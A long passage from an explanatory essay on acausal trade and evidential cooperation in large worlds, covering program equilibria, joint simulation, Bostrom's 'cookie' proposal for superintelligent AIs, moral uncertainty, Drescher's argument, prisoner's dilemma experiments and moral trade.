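Agents who can't communicate also can't agree on a method, so it helps that these methods are compatible. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves that FairBot and the program with the small chance of cooperating outright cooperate with each other. That program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it cooperates whenever FairBot does. If FairBot could prove that the program cooperates, FairBot would cooperate, and so would the program. By Löb's theorem, again,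 it follows that such a proof exists. Pairing the exact-match program with either of them leads to mutual defection.

Both methods waste help on a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues designed a stricter program, PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a constant defector. PrudentBot is compatible with Oesterheld's program only if it tolerates that program's small chance of cooperating regardless of its opponent. Filan thinks this strictness is important, because most things in the world aren't agents and behave the same however we treat them. Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting unconditional cooperators is wise. An opponent might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator and a second program that cooperates only with programs that treat the first one well. A program that meets the unconditional cooperator then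 can't rule out that it is in a simulation run by the second program.

Another drawback of proofs, as Cooper and colleagues point out, is that in practice we may be unable to prove anything useful about a large neural network, even though we can run it. Filan and Oesterheld both treat the proofs as an idealised model of agents who have good reasons for their beliefs about each other.

### Watching a simulation together

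In *Robust program equilibrium*, each program runs its own simulations. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) instead gives both players a device that simulates their whole encounter and shows them the result before they choose.

A single simulation would achieve nothing if the simulated players had no device. Players who saw a simulation would know that they were real and that nobody would respond to their choice, so they would defect. The simulated players therefore have the same device, as do the players in their simulation, and so on. At each level, there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device does not run another simulation. The players at the deepest level have nothing to watch and choose first. The players one level up see those choices and then make their own, and this continues up to the real players, whose choices alone determine the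 payoffs. Any player making a choice may be real or may be in a simulation that others are about to watch.

The main theorem is that if the device runs each further simulation with probability p, the game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which each round counts p times as much as the round before. This means that any given strategies have the same expected payoffs in both games. The deepest simulation serves as the first round and the real encounter as the last. The chance that exactly k simulated rounds come before the real one is p^k × (1 − p), which is also the weight of round k + 1 in the repeated game.

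Players can therefore cooperate for the same reasons as in a repeated game. Suppose each player cooperates until they see a defection in a simulation, and defects from then on. With p at 0.99 and the payoffs of the button game, a player who has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real. If the player is real, defecting earns $3. Otherwise, it makes everyone at higher levels defect, including the real players, who then get $1 each. Defecting therefore yields $1.02 on average, compared with $2 for cooperating.

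The device also has the same problems as repeated games. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so are many unfair arrangements. For example, one player could insist on defecting while the other cooperates whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten. If the number of simulations has a fixed limit, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma unravels, as it does in a repeated game with a known last round. Agents who can never interact also have no shared device, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

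### Why a simulation can move a causal reasoner

The earlier argument about Newcomb's problem, in which the chooser might be the predictor's simulation, also applies to the running example. Suppose the suffering reducer is a causal reasoner, and let s be the probability that she is a copy the art lover is running to decide whether to help. If she is that copy, her helping causes him to relieve 100 units of real suffering. If she is real, she gives up 1 unit by helping and nothing else changes. She should therefore help if 100s exceeds 1 − s, which happens when s is above 1/101, or just under 1%.

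This argument assumes that she cares about suffering in the real world even if she is simulated. Kovarik and colleagues assume the same, and think it natural for an AI system whose designers want results in the real world. The argument also assumes that she can't tell whether she is simulated. They see no obstacle to this in principle for a program that receives only a stream of data, since a simulator can supply the same stream. In practice, the difficulty depends on how much of the world the program interacts with. They describe two donors whose programs each name an amount to give to charity and receive only a list of earlier simulated amounts. That situation is easy to simulate perfectly. If the programs had to log in to the donors' bank accounts, the simulator would have to simulate the banks as well. To simulate the suffering reducer convincingly, the art lover would need to reproduce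 everything she might check.

More abstract predictions don't have this effect. The art lover might prove a theorem about how she decides, or infer her choice from what he knows about how minds like hers evolved. Neither method creates a copy of her that deliberates, so she has no reason to suspect that she is part of his prediction. Her choice can't cause what he has already concluded, so if she reasons causally, she keeps her unit. An evidential reasoner would help in both cases, because her choice is evidence of what he predicted. Critch makes a similar point about programs that read each other's code. Each program benefits because the other predicts its cooperation, and that prediction comes before its own output. Critch concludes that causal decision theory can't adequately describe such programs.

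A causal reasoner is in a better position when writing a program than when already running as one. If the other player will read the code before choosing, writing a cooperative program can influence that choice, which is an ordinary causal reason to write one. Program games therefore don't depend on any controversial view about Newcomb's problem. But the suffering reducer can't send the art lover her code or anything else, so committing herself in advance can't make him more likely to predict that she'll cooperate.

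### When only one party needs a model

The regress arises only if each party's choice depends on a prediction of the other's. Oesterheld told Filan that the obvious program, which runs its opponent and copies its move, works well if one player submits it first and the other then chooses a program in response. The second player can see that the first program will cooperate if theirs does, so they have good reason to submit a program that simply cooperates.

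In the running case, the art lover might belong to a much more advanced civilisation that can predict the suffering reducer in detail. She can't predict him in the same way, but she only needs good reason to believe that he rewards those he predicts will help. She can then help without working out what he will do in her particular case.

This avoids the regress, but the suffering reducer still needs a reason to trust the art lover, who would do best if she believed in his policy and helped while he kept his resources. In the program game, the second player can read the first player's program, so the first can't pretend. The suffering reducer can't read the art lover's policy, so she has to infer from general considerations that agents like him stick to such policies, perhaps because they too expect others to predict their behavior. So she doesn't need a detailed simulation of him, but she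 does need some understanding of what he would find worthwhile.

### Bostrom's cookies

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) proposed using this kind of trade between AI systems as a fallback in case humanity builds a superintelligent AI before anyone knows how to give it good values. We would give the AI an additional goal that distant AIs can satisfy with very few resources. They could then satisfy that goal in exchange for influence over the AI's behaviour, and some of them might use that influence to help us.

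Bostrom's example of such a goal is to have a "cookie", perhaps a particular one-megabyte file, in every region of space the size of our observable universe. Our AI can make a cookie only in its own region, but a superintelligence elsewhere could make one there using almost none of its resources. Bostrom calls a value like this porous because it applies across a vast volume but leaves nearly all of that volume free for other uses.

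To see how much influence a cookie might buy, let U₁ be how well the AI achieves its main goal, such as making paperclips, and let U₂ be the fraction of distant AIs that make a cookie. Apart from a tiny extra term, the AI maximises

U₁ × (1 + γU₂),

where γ sets the importance of cookies. Bostrom supposes that γ is 0.1 and that the AI controls 100 billion galaxies, and estimates that it would give up a billion of them to persuade another 1% of AIs to make cookies. The formula actually gives about 100 million, because raising U₂ by 0.01 raises the total by only 0.1%. Bostrom then assumes that the distant AIs capture only 1% of the gains from trade, that only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have only 1% of the say in what these AIs do. Humanity would still get a thousand galaxies by Bostrom's estimate, or a hundred with the corrected figure.

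No signal passes between the parties, so distant AIs have to guess what the cookie is. Bostrom therefore wants it to be easy for us to specify and easy for a superintelligence to guess, but hard for a civilisation like ours to discover, since we would have little to offer in return. The guess doesn't have to be exact, because a superintelligence could make a septillion different cookies using few of its resources. The human genome would be a poor choice for limiting the recipe to AIs from human-like civilisations. In a small universe, probably nobody else has our genome. A universe large enough for others to have it would also contain AIs that wanted almost any genome one could name, so a trader could make one at random and still please somebody.

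Bostrom also has to ensure that our AI is rewarded only for cookies that result from the trade. If many AIs want cookies, ours might expect distant AIs to make its favourite kind anyway, and so have no reason to do anything in return. Bostrom suggests counting a cookie only if its maker built it in order to trade with our AI, and would have made fewer of that kind if our AI had wanted another. If U₂ were the fraction of all superintelligences that make cookies, a distant AI could gain influence by copying itself, so Bostrom would count only superintelligences that arose independently. The proposal still works only if acausal trade tends to lead to cooperation in general. Bostrom assumes this and suggests that a good future may depend on it whether or not anyone builds an AI that wants cookies.

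### Davidson's simulated Earth

Traders on this scale would need to know what sorts of civilisation exist and what they want. *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* (Davidson, 2026) argues that a simulated Earth would be a useful source of this information. Our civilisation appears to be close to being able to make binding deals. A trader could run the simulation forward to learn who ends up with power once AI matches human abilities, what they value and whether they are willing to trade.

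Simulators might have other motives, such as entertainment or studying alternative histories. Davidson replies that their simulations would still contain information that traders want, so the simulators would sell it to traders in their own universe, who would then need to run fewer simulations. Commenters on the post objected that people often produce information that would be useful to others without selling it. Simulations made for entertainment might also be misleading. If their makers ran each event ten times and kept the most exciting version, traders would learn less about how civilisations usually develop. A simulation run late in a universe's history might come after the universe's inhabitants had settled their deals or used up most of what they could trade.

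Another objection is that nobody has a satisfactory decision theory, so we can't be confident that acausal trade happens at all. Davidson thinks this requires too much certainty. It would be enough for some powerful agents to accept a theory that recommends such trade, and several theories seem to. Even causal reasoners could trade if they thought they might be in a simulation. The critic answered that people are bad at surveying the possible solutions to a philosophical problem, and that decision theorists overlooked updateless reasoning for the field's first fifty years. Simulating every civilisation is also impossible, and if traders rely on samples, some civilisations may free ride.

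The objection about decision theory matters more than those about selling and entertainment. If agents trade acausally, they have a strong reason to run such simulations themselves, whatever other simulators do. But the usefulness of the information can't show that anyone is trading. Davidson's argument is about what a simulation of us would be used for, and it gives little independent reason to think we are in one.

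### What the art lover must do

For prediction to pass the threshold of one percentage point, the art lover must have a model of the suffering reducer, or of a sample of agents similar enough to her for her choice to be evidence about theirs. The model must be able to tell whether she will help, and he must act on the result. Let m be the chance that he has such a model and d the chance that he acts on what it predicts. Let h be the chance that the model predicts help if she is going to help, and f the chance that it predicts help if she isn't. An evidential reasoner in her position should then help if

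m × (h − f) × d > 0.01.

If m is 0.1, h is 0.7, f is 0.3 and d is 0.5, the product is 0.02 and she should help. If d is 0.2, the product is 0.008 and she should keep her unit.

The term h − f shows why a good record of predictions isn't enough. Suppose the art lover knows that 90% of agents in her position help, and so predicts help every time. He is right 90% of the time, but h and f are both 1, so he predicts the same thing whether or not she helps. For his prediction to depend on her choice, he would have to know something about her that distinguishes agents who help from those who don't, even though he has never received any information from her.

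## Altruism and moral uncertainty: helping because of one's own values or doubts

So far, the suffering reducer has helped art only to get more suffering relieved elsewhere. Other people in her position might build the artistic society without expecting anything in return. An altruist would do it because she also values art a little. Someone unsure about morality might do it because she thinks art might matter, even if she considers it unlikely.

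### An altruist and a doubter

Suppose the altruist cares mainly about suffering but counts each unit of art as K units of reduced suffering. Building the artistic society is then worth 100 × K to her, and using her resources to reduce suffering is worth 1. She should build it if K is above 0.01. If K is 0.02, she gives up 1 unit of reduced suffering for art she values at 2 units.

The distant art lover will never hear of the new society, so it can't make him happier, and someone who cared only about his happiness would have no reason to build it. The altruist has to value art itself, or think it good that people get what they want even if they never find out.

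The doubter thinks that probably only suffering matters, but gives probability p to the view that only art matters. She chooses whatever has the highest expected moral value. Building the society achieves 100 units if the art view is right and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 100p. Relieving suffering achieves 1 unit if the suffering view is right and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 1 − p. She should therefore build the society if p is above 1/101, which is just under 1%. This threshold is slightly lower than the altruist's because any probability the doubter gives to the art view reduces the probability of the suffering view, whereas the altruist still gives suffering its full weight.

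The calculation assumes that a unit of art, if the art view is right, matters as much as a unit of reduced suffering if the suffering view is right. If the unit of art matters s times as much, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + 100s).

| How much a unit of art matters if the art view is right (s) | Probability she must give the art view |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 50% |

The altruist's K is how much she cares about art, but the doubter can't set s from her preferences, because she is asking how two rival theories compare. One proposal is variance voting, which rescales the theories so that the values they assign to the available options have equal variance. Oesterheld learned of it from the literature on moral uncertainty and thinks it is the most promising way to weigh different value systems in ECL. If the doubter applied it to these two options alone, the gap between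 them would be equally large on both views. Then s would be 0.01, and she would follow whichever view she found more likely. She would get a low threshold only if she rescaled over a wider range of choices in which 100 units of art was still a large amount.

### Similar thresholds for different quantities

With two agents, the threshold for ECL in the running case is also 0.01. The three thresholds are nearly equal because each comes from comparing a loss of 1 with a gain of 100. But the altruist's threshold applies to how much she cares about art, and the doubter's to how likely she thinks it is that art matters. The threshold for ECL applies to how much more likely the art lover is to help if the suffering reducer helps.

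An agent can therefore pass one test and fail the others. A suffering reducer with no interest in art and no moral doubts should still help if her influence on the art lover is 0.6. An altruist with a K of 0.05 should help even if the art lover's decisions are unrelated to hers, and so should a doubter who gives the art view a 5% chance of being right.

For the altruist and the doubter, the benefit of 100 is the art they can create themselves, while for the suffering reducer it is the suffering the art lover can relieve. Suppose the artistic society were worth only 50 units of art, but the art lover could still relieve 100 units of suffering. The altruist would need a K above 0.02 and the doubter a probability above 1/51, but the suffering reducer's threshold would still be 0.01, as long as the art lover's choice remained correlated with hers. If instead he could relieve only 50 units of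 suffering, her threshold would double to 0.02 and theirs would stay the same.

### Sadists, infants and an empty universe

In Oesterheld's donation game for sadists, the twenty players enjoy only torturing people and win hours of torture instead of money. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier donation game, so each player who sends C gives the others 38 hours in total, and each player who sends D gets 5 hours. If all the players send C, the victims suffer 760 hours of torture, compared with 100 if all the players send D. Players who think alike should send C if each wants to spend as many hours as possible torturing people.

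An altruist who cared about the victims would send D. If her choice were correlated with the other players' choices, she would have even more reason to, since each player who switched from C to D would spare the victims 33 hours. A sadist who suspected that torture was wrong would also have some reason to send D. Oesterheld thinks that most real sadists probably have other goals as well, and that many recognise their urges as morally wrong. Decision theory might nudge those people towards seeking help. One could add moral rules to a decision theory, but pure sadists, who have no other goals, would serve their own goals better by using the version without them.

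The example is part of Oesterheld's reply to an objection from moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. If every rational agent eventually discovered those facts and adopted the same values, cooperators would have no differing values to trade off, though they might still need to coordinate. Oesterheld doubts that this would happen, because a decision theory doesn't tell anyone which goals to adopt. Even if values did eventually converge, moral uncertainty would still be a reason to help, because someone who hadn't yet discovered the moral facts could be wrong about them. Oesterheld himself doesn't believe that moral theories can be true or false. Someone who takes that position can't be unsure which theory is true, but can still have a reason to cooperate through ECL.

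The two approaches can still support similar policies. Oesterheld compares ECL with Evan Gregg Williams's 2011 dissertation on what to do if everyone has some access to moral truth but nobody's is reliable. Williams defends democracy and liberty, partly because they give more power to people who may be right. ECL can also be a reason to help others pursue their goals, but mainly when their values are likely to be common among distant cooperators. Transferring power from a dictator to the people might do nothing for those values.

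ECL and ordinary morality also differ over whose welfare counts. Infants and animals don't reason about correlated choices, so helping them for their own sake isn't evidence that anyone will help us. Neither is helping a committed causal reasoner who would defect even against her own copy. Oesterheld still cares about the welfare of all of them and expects that most people do too. Among those who do cooperate, ECL can favour agents whose decisions are more closely correlated with ours, whereas few people think a stranger's suffering matters more because the stranger reasons about Newcomb's problem as they do.

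Infants and animals can still benefit from ECL if other cooperators care about them. Oesterheld imagines a distant civilisation of billions of happy, law-abiding artists who enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent creatures every year. Many people who care about distant aliens would object to this, and cooperators elsewhere may likewise object to how humans treat animals. If they do, their preferences would give someone on Earth who practises ECL a reason to treat animals better. How well this protects animals would depend on how common that concern is among cooperators.

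Updateless reasoning makes the difference a little smaller still. An updateless agent may keep helping others even after learning that they don't cooperate, if helping regardless was the best policy to adopt beforehand.

The reasons are easiest to tell apart when an agent learns something new. The table shows which reasons would still apply after various discoveries, assuming the altruist values art itself.

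| Discovery | Altruist's reason | Doubter's reason | ECL reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distant agents exist | Remains | Remains | Gone |
| Distant agents exist, but their choices have nothing to do with hers | Remains | Remains | Gone |
| Art certainly has no moral value | Remains if she still likes art | Gone | Remains |
| No distant agent can relieve any suffering | Remains | Remains | Gone |

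Oesterheld uses the first of these discoveries in an argument about designing AI. People could build an AI that directly values whatever distant cooperators value, or one that reasons well about decisions and works out for itself whether to cooperate. If no other agents turned out to exist, the second kind could stop compromising, while the first would keep serving their values regardless, much as an altruist would. If ECL turned out to be a mistake, people would have done much better to give the AI their own values.

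### Drescher's argument for morality

Some writers have hoped to derive morality from the reasoning behind ECL. The computer scientist Gary Drescher, in *Good and Real* (2006), argues that people can have a self-interested reason to follow something like the Golden Rule.

Drescher's 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, begins with the idea that we sometimes have a choice about things we can't cause. Suppose the universe is deterministic, and Drescher wants its state a billion years ago to have been one that, by the laws of physics, leads to his right hand being up now. He need only raise his hand. This doesn't change the past, but if he raises his hand, the past must have been that way. Drescher thinks the same relation justifies taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, even when both boxes are transparent and the chooser can see the million dollars, because only people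 who would leave the other box ever see the money.

Drescher next considers a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the other gets nothing. Like Hofstadter, Drescher argues that players who are both sure to find the correct answer can expect to reach the same one, so each should cooperate.

Finally, Drescher extends the argument to people who can't repay each other. A person's decision to help a stranger may mirror someone else's decision to help that person, even if the two helpers never learn of each other. Someone who knows they have already been helped can still have a reason to help others, just as the chooser with transparent boxes has a reason to leave the smaller prize. The result resembles the Golden Rule and Kant's categorical imperative, but the reason for helping is still, in Drescher's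 words, "ultimately grounded in your own goals".

Drescher acknowledged that the argument assumes perfectly rational players who know that the others are rational too, and he knew of no fully satisfactory way to extend it to ordinary people. An evidential reasoner wouldn't need anything like perfect symmetry in the $99 game. By the calculation used for the game with two buttons, cooperating is better if it raises the probability that the other player cooperates by more than 1/99, or about one percentage point. It is hard to show that ordinary people's choices are linked even that strongly once they have other evidence about each other.

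Two reviewers of Drescher's *Good and Real* have also questioned what he calls a subjunctive means-end relation, on which his whole argument depends. The philosopher Tom Clark, in a 2006 review, describes the resulting ethics as enlightened self-interest but did not find the relation intuitive on a first reading. A reviewer on the Bayesian Investor blog, writing in 2009, accepts the book's conclusions about Newcomb's problem and morality but not its reasoning. This reviewer can't see why the relation should count as more than a correlation unless it is really a kind of causation, and would rather say that taking one box causes the money to be there.

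Oesterheld accepts much of the reasoning about cooperation but denies that it explains what morality is. Oesterheld illustrates the difference with two imaginary philosophers from Yudkowsky. One cares about everyone but advises people to be selfish, because selfish people make society better off. The other recommends altruism for purely selfish reasons, because altruists have happier and more successful lives. Drescher's argument supports only the second, selfishly motivated kind of altruism.

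In Oesterheld's view, the argument also doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is", because it starts from goals that the agent already has. An egoist in sixteenth-century Spain had excellent reasons to behave like a devout Catholic, since people who weren't good Catholics faced punishment, but that doesn't make egoism the foundation of Catholic ethics.

This reply refutes the claim that the reasoning is a foundation for morality. The same reasoning gives the twenty sadists a reason to cooperate, so whether the result is moral must depend mostly on the goals people start with. The reply is compatible with a more modest claim, that people who don't care about others sometimes have a reason to treat them as if they did. Oesterheld thinks even that reason is weak between people on Earth, where Drescher applies it. There are relatively few people here, and they usually deal with each other repeatedly,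 so they can cooperate for ordinary causal reasons.

### How people play in experiments

Experiments can show whether people already cooperate because they expect others to choose as they do. This matters for ECL because a cooperator's choice is evidence only about agents who might act for similar reasons.

When Hofstadter tried the donation game on twenty friends and colleagues, he hoped that everyone would cooperate and expected that most would. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. With the payoffs of Oesterheld's version, each defector would have received $17 and each cooperator $10. If everyone had cooperated, each would have received $38.

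Several of the cooperators Oesterheld quotes had reasons unrelated to superrationality. Chris Morgan couldn't predict what the others would do and flipped a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Charles Brenner didn't want an international magazine to report that he had defected. Sidney Nagel, who defected, lost sleep over the problem. He wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, because his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's.

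Scott Buresh came closest to the superrational argument but defected. He assumed that the others went through the same mental process as he did. Since he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, he predicted that six or seven players would cooperate, which was almost exactly right. Treating that number as fixed, he calculated that defecting would earn him about three times as much. A superrational player would have asked what rate of cooperation would be best if everyone adopted it. With Oesterheld's payoffs, if everyone cooperates with probability x, each player can expect 38x + 5(1 − x) dollars, which is $16 if x is one third and $38 if x is one.

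These are anecdotes from one group of acquaintances, but they show that people can make the same choice for very different reasons. We therefore can't tell how many people reason superrationally just by counting cooperators.

In a prisoner's dilemma experiment devised by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in 1992, the same participants played some rounds knowing the other player's choice and others without knowing it. Oesterheld discusses this experiment using figures reported by Pothos and colleagues in 2011.

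| What participants knew | Share who defected | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 97% | 3% |
| The other player had cooperated | 84% | 16% |
| Nothing about the other player's choice | 63% | 37% |

Self-interested causal reasoners would defect every time. Some participants may have been kind, or wanted to return a favour, which could explain why cooperation rose from 3% when they knew the other player had defected to 16% when they knew the other player had cooperated. But participants who didn't know the other player's choice were still facing either a cooperator or a defector. If they had considered what they would do in each case, between 3% and 16% of them should have cooperated, but 37% did.

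Evidential reasoning could explain the difference, because a player's choice is evidence about the other player's choice only while the other's choice is unknown. Oesterheld notes that altruism and concern for reputation don't explain the pattern, since either should make people more willing to cooperate with a known cooperator. The usual explanation is that the participants were irrational; for instance, they may not have thought through what they would do in each case. The percentages don't settle which explanation is right, because someone who reasons evidentially would behave the same way as someone who vaguely hopes that cooperating will bring luck.

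In a 2009 study that Oesterheld also cites, Fischer asked players how likely their opponent was to make the same choice as they did. Players who gave higher probabilities cooperated more. This is closer to what evidential reasoning predicts, but the estimates could instead result from the choice, since people who have already decided to cooperate may tell themselves that others will too.

People also cooperate in one-shot games for other reasons. Yudkowsky argues in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* that people can't really pretend to be selfish, because they have evolved a sense of fairness and sympathy, so players told to care only about their own payoff may still care about the other person's. Kanazawa and Fontaine found in 2013 that people's choices changed when a video image of another participant gave a subtle cue that their reputation might be at stake. Cultural norms may also play a part,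 and some players may not have understood the game. These explanations could account for much of the cooperation in ordinary experiments, but they don't easily explain why people would cooperate more with someone whose choice they don't know than with a known cooperator.

Drescher thinks people take such correlations into account without having a theory about them. The philosopher John Leslie sees a hint of the same reasoning in voters who ask what would happen if everyone in their party stayed in bed. People who have only an intuition, with no theory behind it, may give it up when they meet a clever counterargument, which could be why many who study these problems closely end up rejecting it. Oesterheld is inclined to think that people don't have strong intuitions of this kind in daily life. If so, those who take ECL seriously shouldn't expect their choices to be strongly correlated with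 the average person's.

Evolution could have produced either superrationality or altruism. Oesterheld imagines a planet where creatures regularly play donation games with near copies of themselves, and the winners have more offspring. Creatures who cooperate with their near copies would spread. But the same result could come about if creatures evolved to cooperate automatically with close relatives, without reasoning about correlation. Human altruism may have evolved because it helped people pass on their genes, but that doesn't make it a disguised strategy for doing so, since a parent who loves a child cares about the child for the child's own sake.

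### Doubt about how to decide

Someone can be certain that only suffering matters and still be unsure how to act on that view, because she doesn't know which decision theory is right. This uncertainty can lead her to build the artistic society even though she is still convinced that art has no value.

MacAskill and colleagues, including Oesterheld, called their argument for acting on doubts about decision theory the evidentialist's wager. An agent weighs each decision theory by its probability and by how much is at stake if it is true, so the agent can have reason to follow evidential decision theory even if that theory is probably wrong. How probable the theory has to be depends on how many similar agents there are.

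In the two-agent version of the running case, suppose the art lover is 80% likely to choose as the suffering reducer does. According to causal decision theory, helping leaves her 1 unit worse off. According to evidential decision theory, helping raises her expected value from 21 units to 80, a gain of 59. If she assigns probability e to evidential decision theory, she should help if 59e is more than 1 − e, which means e is above 1/60, or about 1.7%.

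In a large world, e can be far smaller. In the earlier example with a million art lovers and a million suffering reducers, her influence is 0.01 on each art lover and 0.5 on each suffering reducer. If evidential decision theory is true, she gains about 500,000 units by helping. Helping still causes her to lose only 1 unit, so an e of about one in 500,000 would be enough.

Unlike the moral doubter, she doesn't need an exchange rate between art and suffering, since she measures success by reduced suffering under both decision theories. But she does have to assume that a given reduction in suffering counts equally whichever theory is true. Someone who always follows the decision theory she considers most likely would reject the wager from the start.

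Critics of the wager object that not every similar agent wants the same things. Some distant agents might make decisions exactly as the suffering reducer does but want more suffering. If she takes one box in Newcomb's problem, that is evidence that they do too, and they will spend their million dollars on increasing suffering. If there are as many of these agents as there are agents who share her goal, the expected good and harm from the distant agents' choices cancel out. Only the effects of her own choice then matter, and the stakes are no higher under evidential decision theory than under causal decision theory.

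Defenders answer that the numbers are very unlikely to be exactly equal, and in a large population a small difference is enough. With a million perfectly correlated agents, of whom 51% share her goal and 49% have the opposite one, her allies outnumber her opponents by 20,000. But she can't act on this difference unless she has some idea which group is larger. She has a little evidence that her allies are, because she is herself an example of an agent with her goal and her way of deciding, and people's values and ways of deciding are probably correlated to some extent. This makes the wager more plausible, but it doesn't show how large the difference is, so figures like one in 500,000 are falsely precise. They also apply to people who are almost certain that causal decision theory is right, and for them the wager comes close to the Pascal-like bet described earlier.

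Even a causal reasoner with no doubts might have a limited reason to cooperate. Oesterheld points out that such a reasoner can benefit by committing now to cooperate with copies that will exist later, because the commitment can influence what they do. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, near copies of everyone are constantly coming into existence in new branches. A causal reasoner could then commit to cooperating with all versions of herself that branch off from now on, some of whom may come to want different things. The commitment could not, however, influence an art lover who already lives in a distant part of space.

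## Moral trade and compromise: helping under a deal

If the suffering reducer and the art lover could talk to each other, they could make a deal. She would build the artistic society, and he would relieve the suffering in his world. Neither would have to adopt the other's values or take a view on Newcomb's problem.

### Trading across moral views

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty but thinks that animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and that Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would do this without the deal, but each makes only a small sacrifice for what they consider a large moral gain.

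A trade is a moral trade only if the parties' different moral views make it worthwhile. If two charities swap a car for a website redesign because they need different things, the swap isn't a moral trade, even if their directors disagree about ethics.

Even people on opposite sides of an issue can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to send both to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can still work if each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other. Each then values the two political donations together as much as $500 for their own side. Sending $2,000 to Oxfam is better if they each think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as it does for their own side.

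Every trade has a default, which is what happens if the parties don't agree, and nobody willingly accepts terms that are worse than the default by their own standards. The suffering reducer can refuse any deal that would bring her less than the 1 unit she could get alone. Ord points out that moral uncertainty has no equivalent default. The doubter in the running case gives some weight to the view that only suffering matters, but if she decides to spend everything on art, nobody can refuse on that view's behalf.

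### What people may concede

Compromise usually means more than trade. Wendt (2024), in *The limits of compromise*, describes it as a situation in which people disagree about the merits of the proposals and must make concessions to reach an agreement. Margalit (2009), in the talk *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, adds that a full compromise recognises the other side's point of view as legitimate. Someone who agrees on a price for a pair of shoes hasn't compromised in this sense. In a political compromise, the stronger side may even ask for less than it could get, to avoid seeming domineering.

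Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has principled reasons to compromise on moral questions. Simon May argues that the only reasons are pragmatic ones, such as political expediency or stability, and that people compromise because they can't get what they think is right. In *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, Kappel (2018) responds that moral disagreement can itself provide principled reasons, which help determine which policy is best all things considered. The suffering reducer's reasons are pragmatic, whether she acts under a deal or because of ECL. She concedes nothing about the value of art, and she would stop building the artistic society if it no longer led to less suffering.

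Margalit also says we must never make a "rotten" compromise, which is an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one that combines cruelty with humiliation. Margalit's 2010 book allows some exceptions, and Wendt quotes a passage in which Margalit would have accepted an offer from Adolf Eichmann to spare a million Hungarian Jews in return for ten thousand trucks. Wendt also doubts that this limit is specific to compromise, since helping to maintain an inhuman regime would be wrong even if everyone involved agreed on it, just as lying and killing would be.

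According to Margalit, most rotten compromises come at the expense of a third party. At Munich in 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia, whose representatives came to the city but weren't allowed to present their case. A deal can benefit everyone who makes it and still harm others. This is also true of ECL, since the victims of the twenty sadists suffer more when the sadists cooperate. Outsiders are protected only by what the cooperators value or by moral rules the cooperators already accept.

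### A contract between the suffering reducer and the art lover

The suffering reducer and the art lover have to be in contact to find each other and settle the terms of a contract. After that, the main obstacle is trust, which Ord divides into two kinds.

Factual trust is confidence that the other party will do as promised. If the art lover keeps his promise, the suffering reducer gets 100 units by keeping hers and 101 by breaking it. Ord notes that this problem is especially awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. If no one can enforce the deal and no one's reputation is at stake, keeping her promise would be wrong under most forms of consequentialism.

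One remedy is for both parties to put money in escrow, which they forfeit if they are caught breaking the deal. Suppose one party would gain 1 unit by breaking their promise and has a 5% chance of being caught. They will keep the promise if their deposit is worth more than 20 units to them.

Repeated dealings can also make promises credible. Suppose the two face the same choice repeatedly, can each check what the other did, and will each stop helping for good if the other cheats. If she cheats, she gains 1 unit now but loses 99 units in every later round. If the chance of another round is always above 1%, she does better by keeping her word.

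Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party wouldn't have done the same thing without a deal. If the art lover was going to relieve the suffering anyway, the trading partner gives up her unit for nothing. Courts can't easily settle what someone would have done, and the parties may not know themselves. Paul might be fairly sure that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian this year, but he can't be sure about the next ten. The prospect of payment can also encourage bad behaviour. Someone who thinks animals don't matter could start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord expects counterfactual trust to be easiest between friends, or people known for their honesty, who make deals over short periods.

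Agents who can never interact can't exchange promises, inspect each other's work or seize a deposit. ECL requires none of these, but a version of the counterfactual question remains, because the suffering reducer gains nothing by helping if the art lover would help anyway.

### A million people with a galaxy each

Rebecca and Christopher gain from their deal because they both value Oxfam's work. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers what could happen if very many people shared a value. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Everyone who wants it benefits once it exists, including those who didn't pay for it.

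In Forethought's main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill their galaxy with simulated copies of themselves or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as the shared good and doesn't care about copies of anyone else. The table shows how much value one person gets, where 1 is the value of a galaxy full of their own copies.

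| | Everyone else funds copies | Everyone else funds the shared good |
|---|---|---|
| Person funds copies | 1 | 1,000.999 |
| Person funds the shared good | 0.001 | 1,000 |

If they all fund the shared good, each person gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much as copies, which is a thousandfold gain. If fewer than a thousand people with these preferences made the agreement, they would be worse off than if they had all funded copies.

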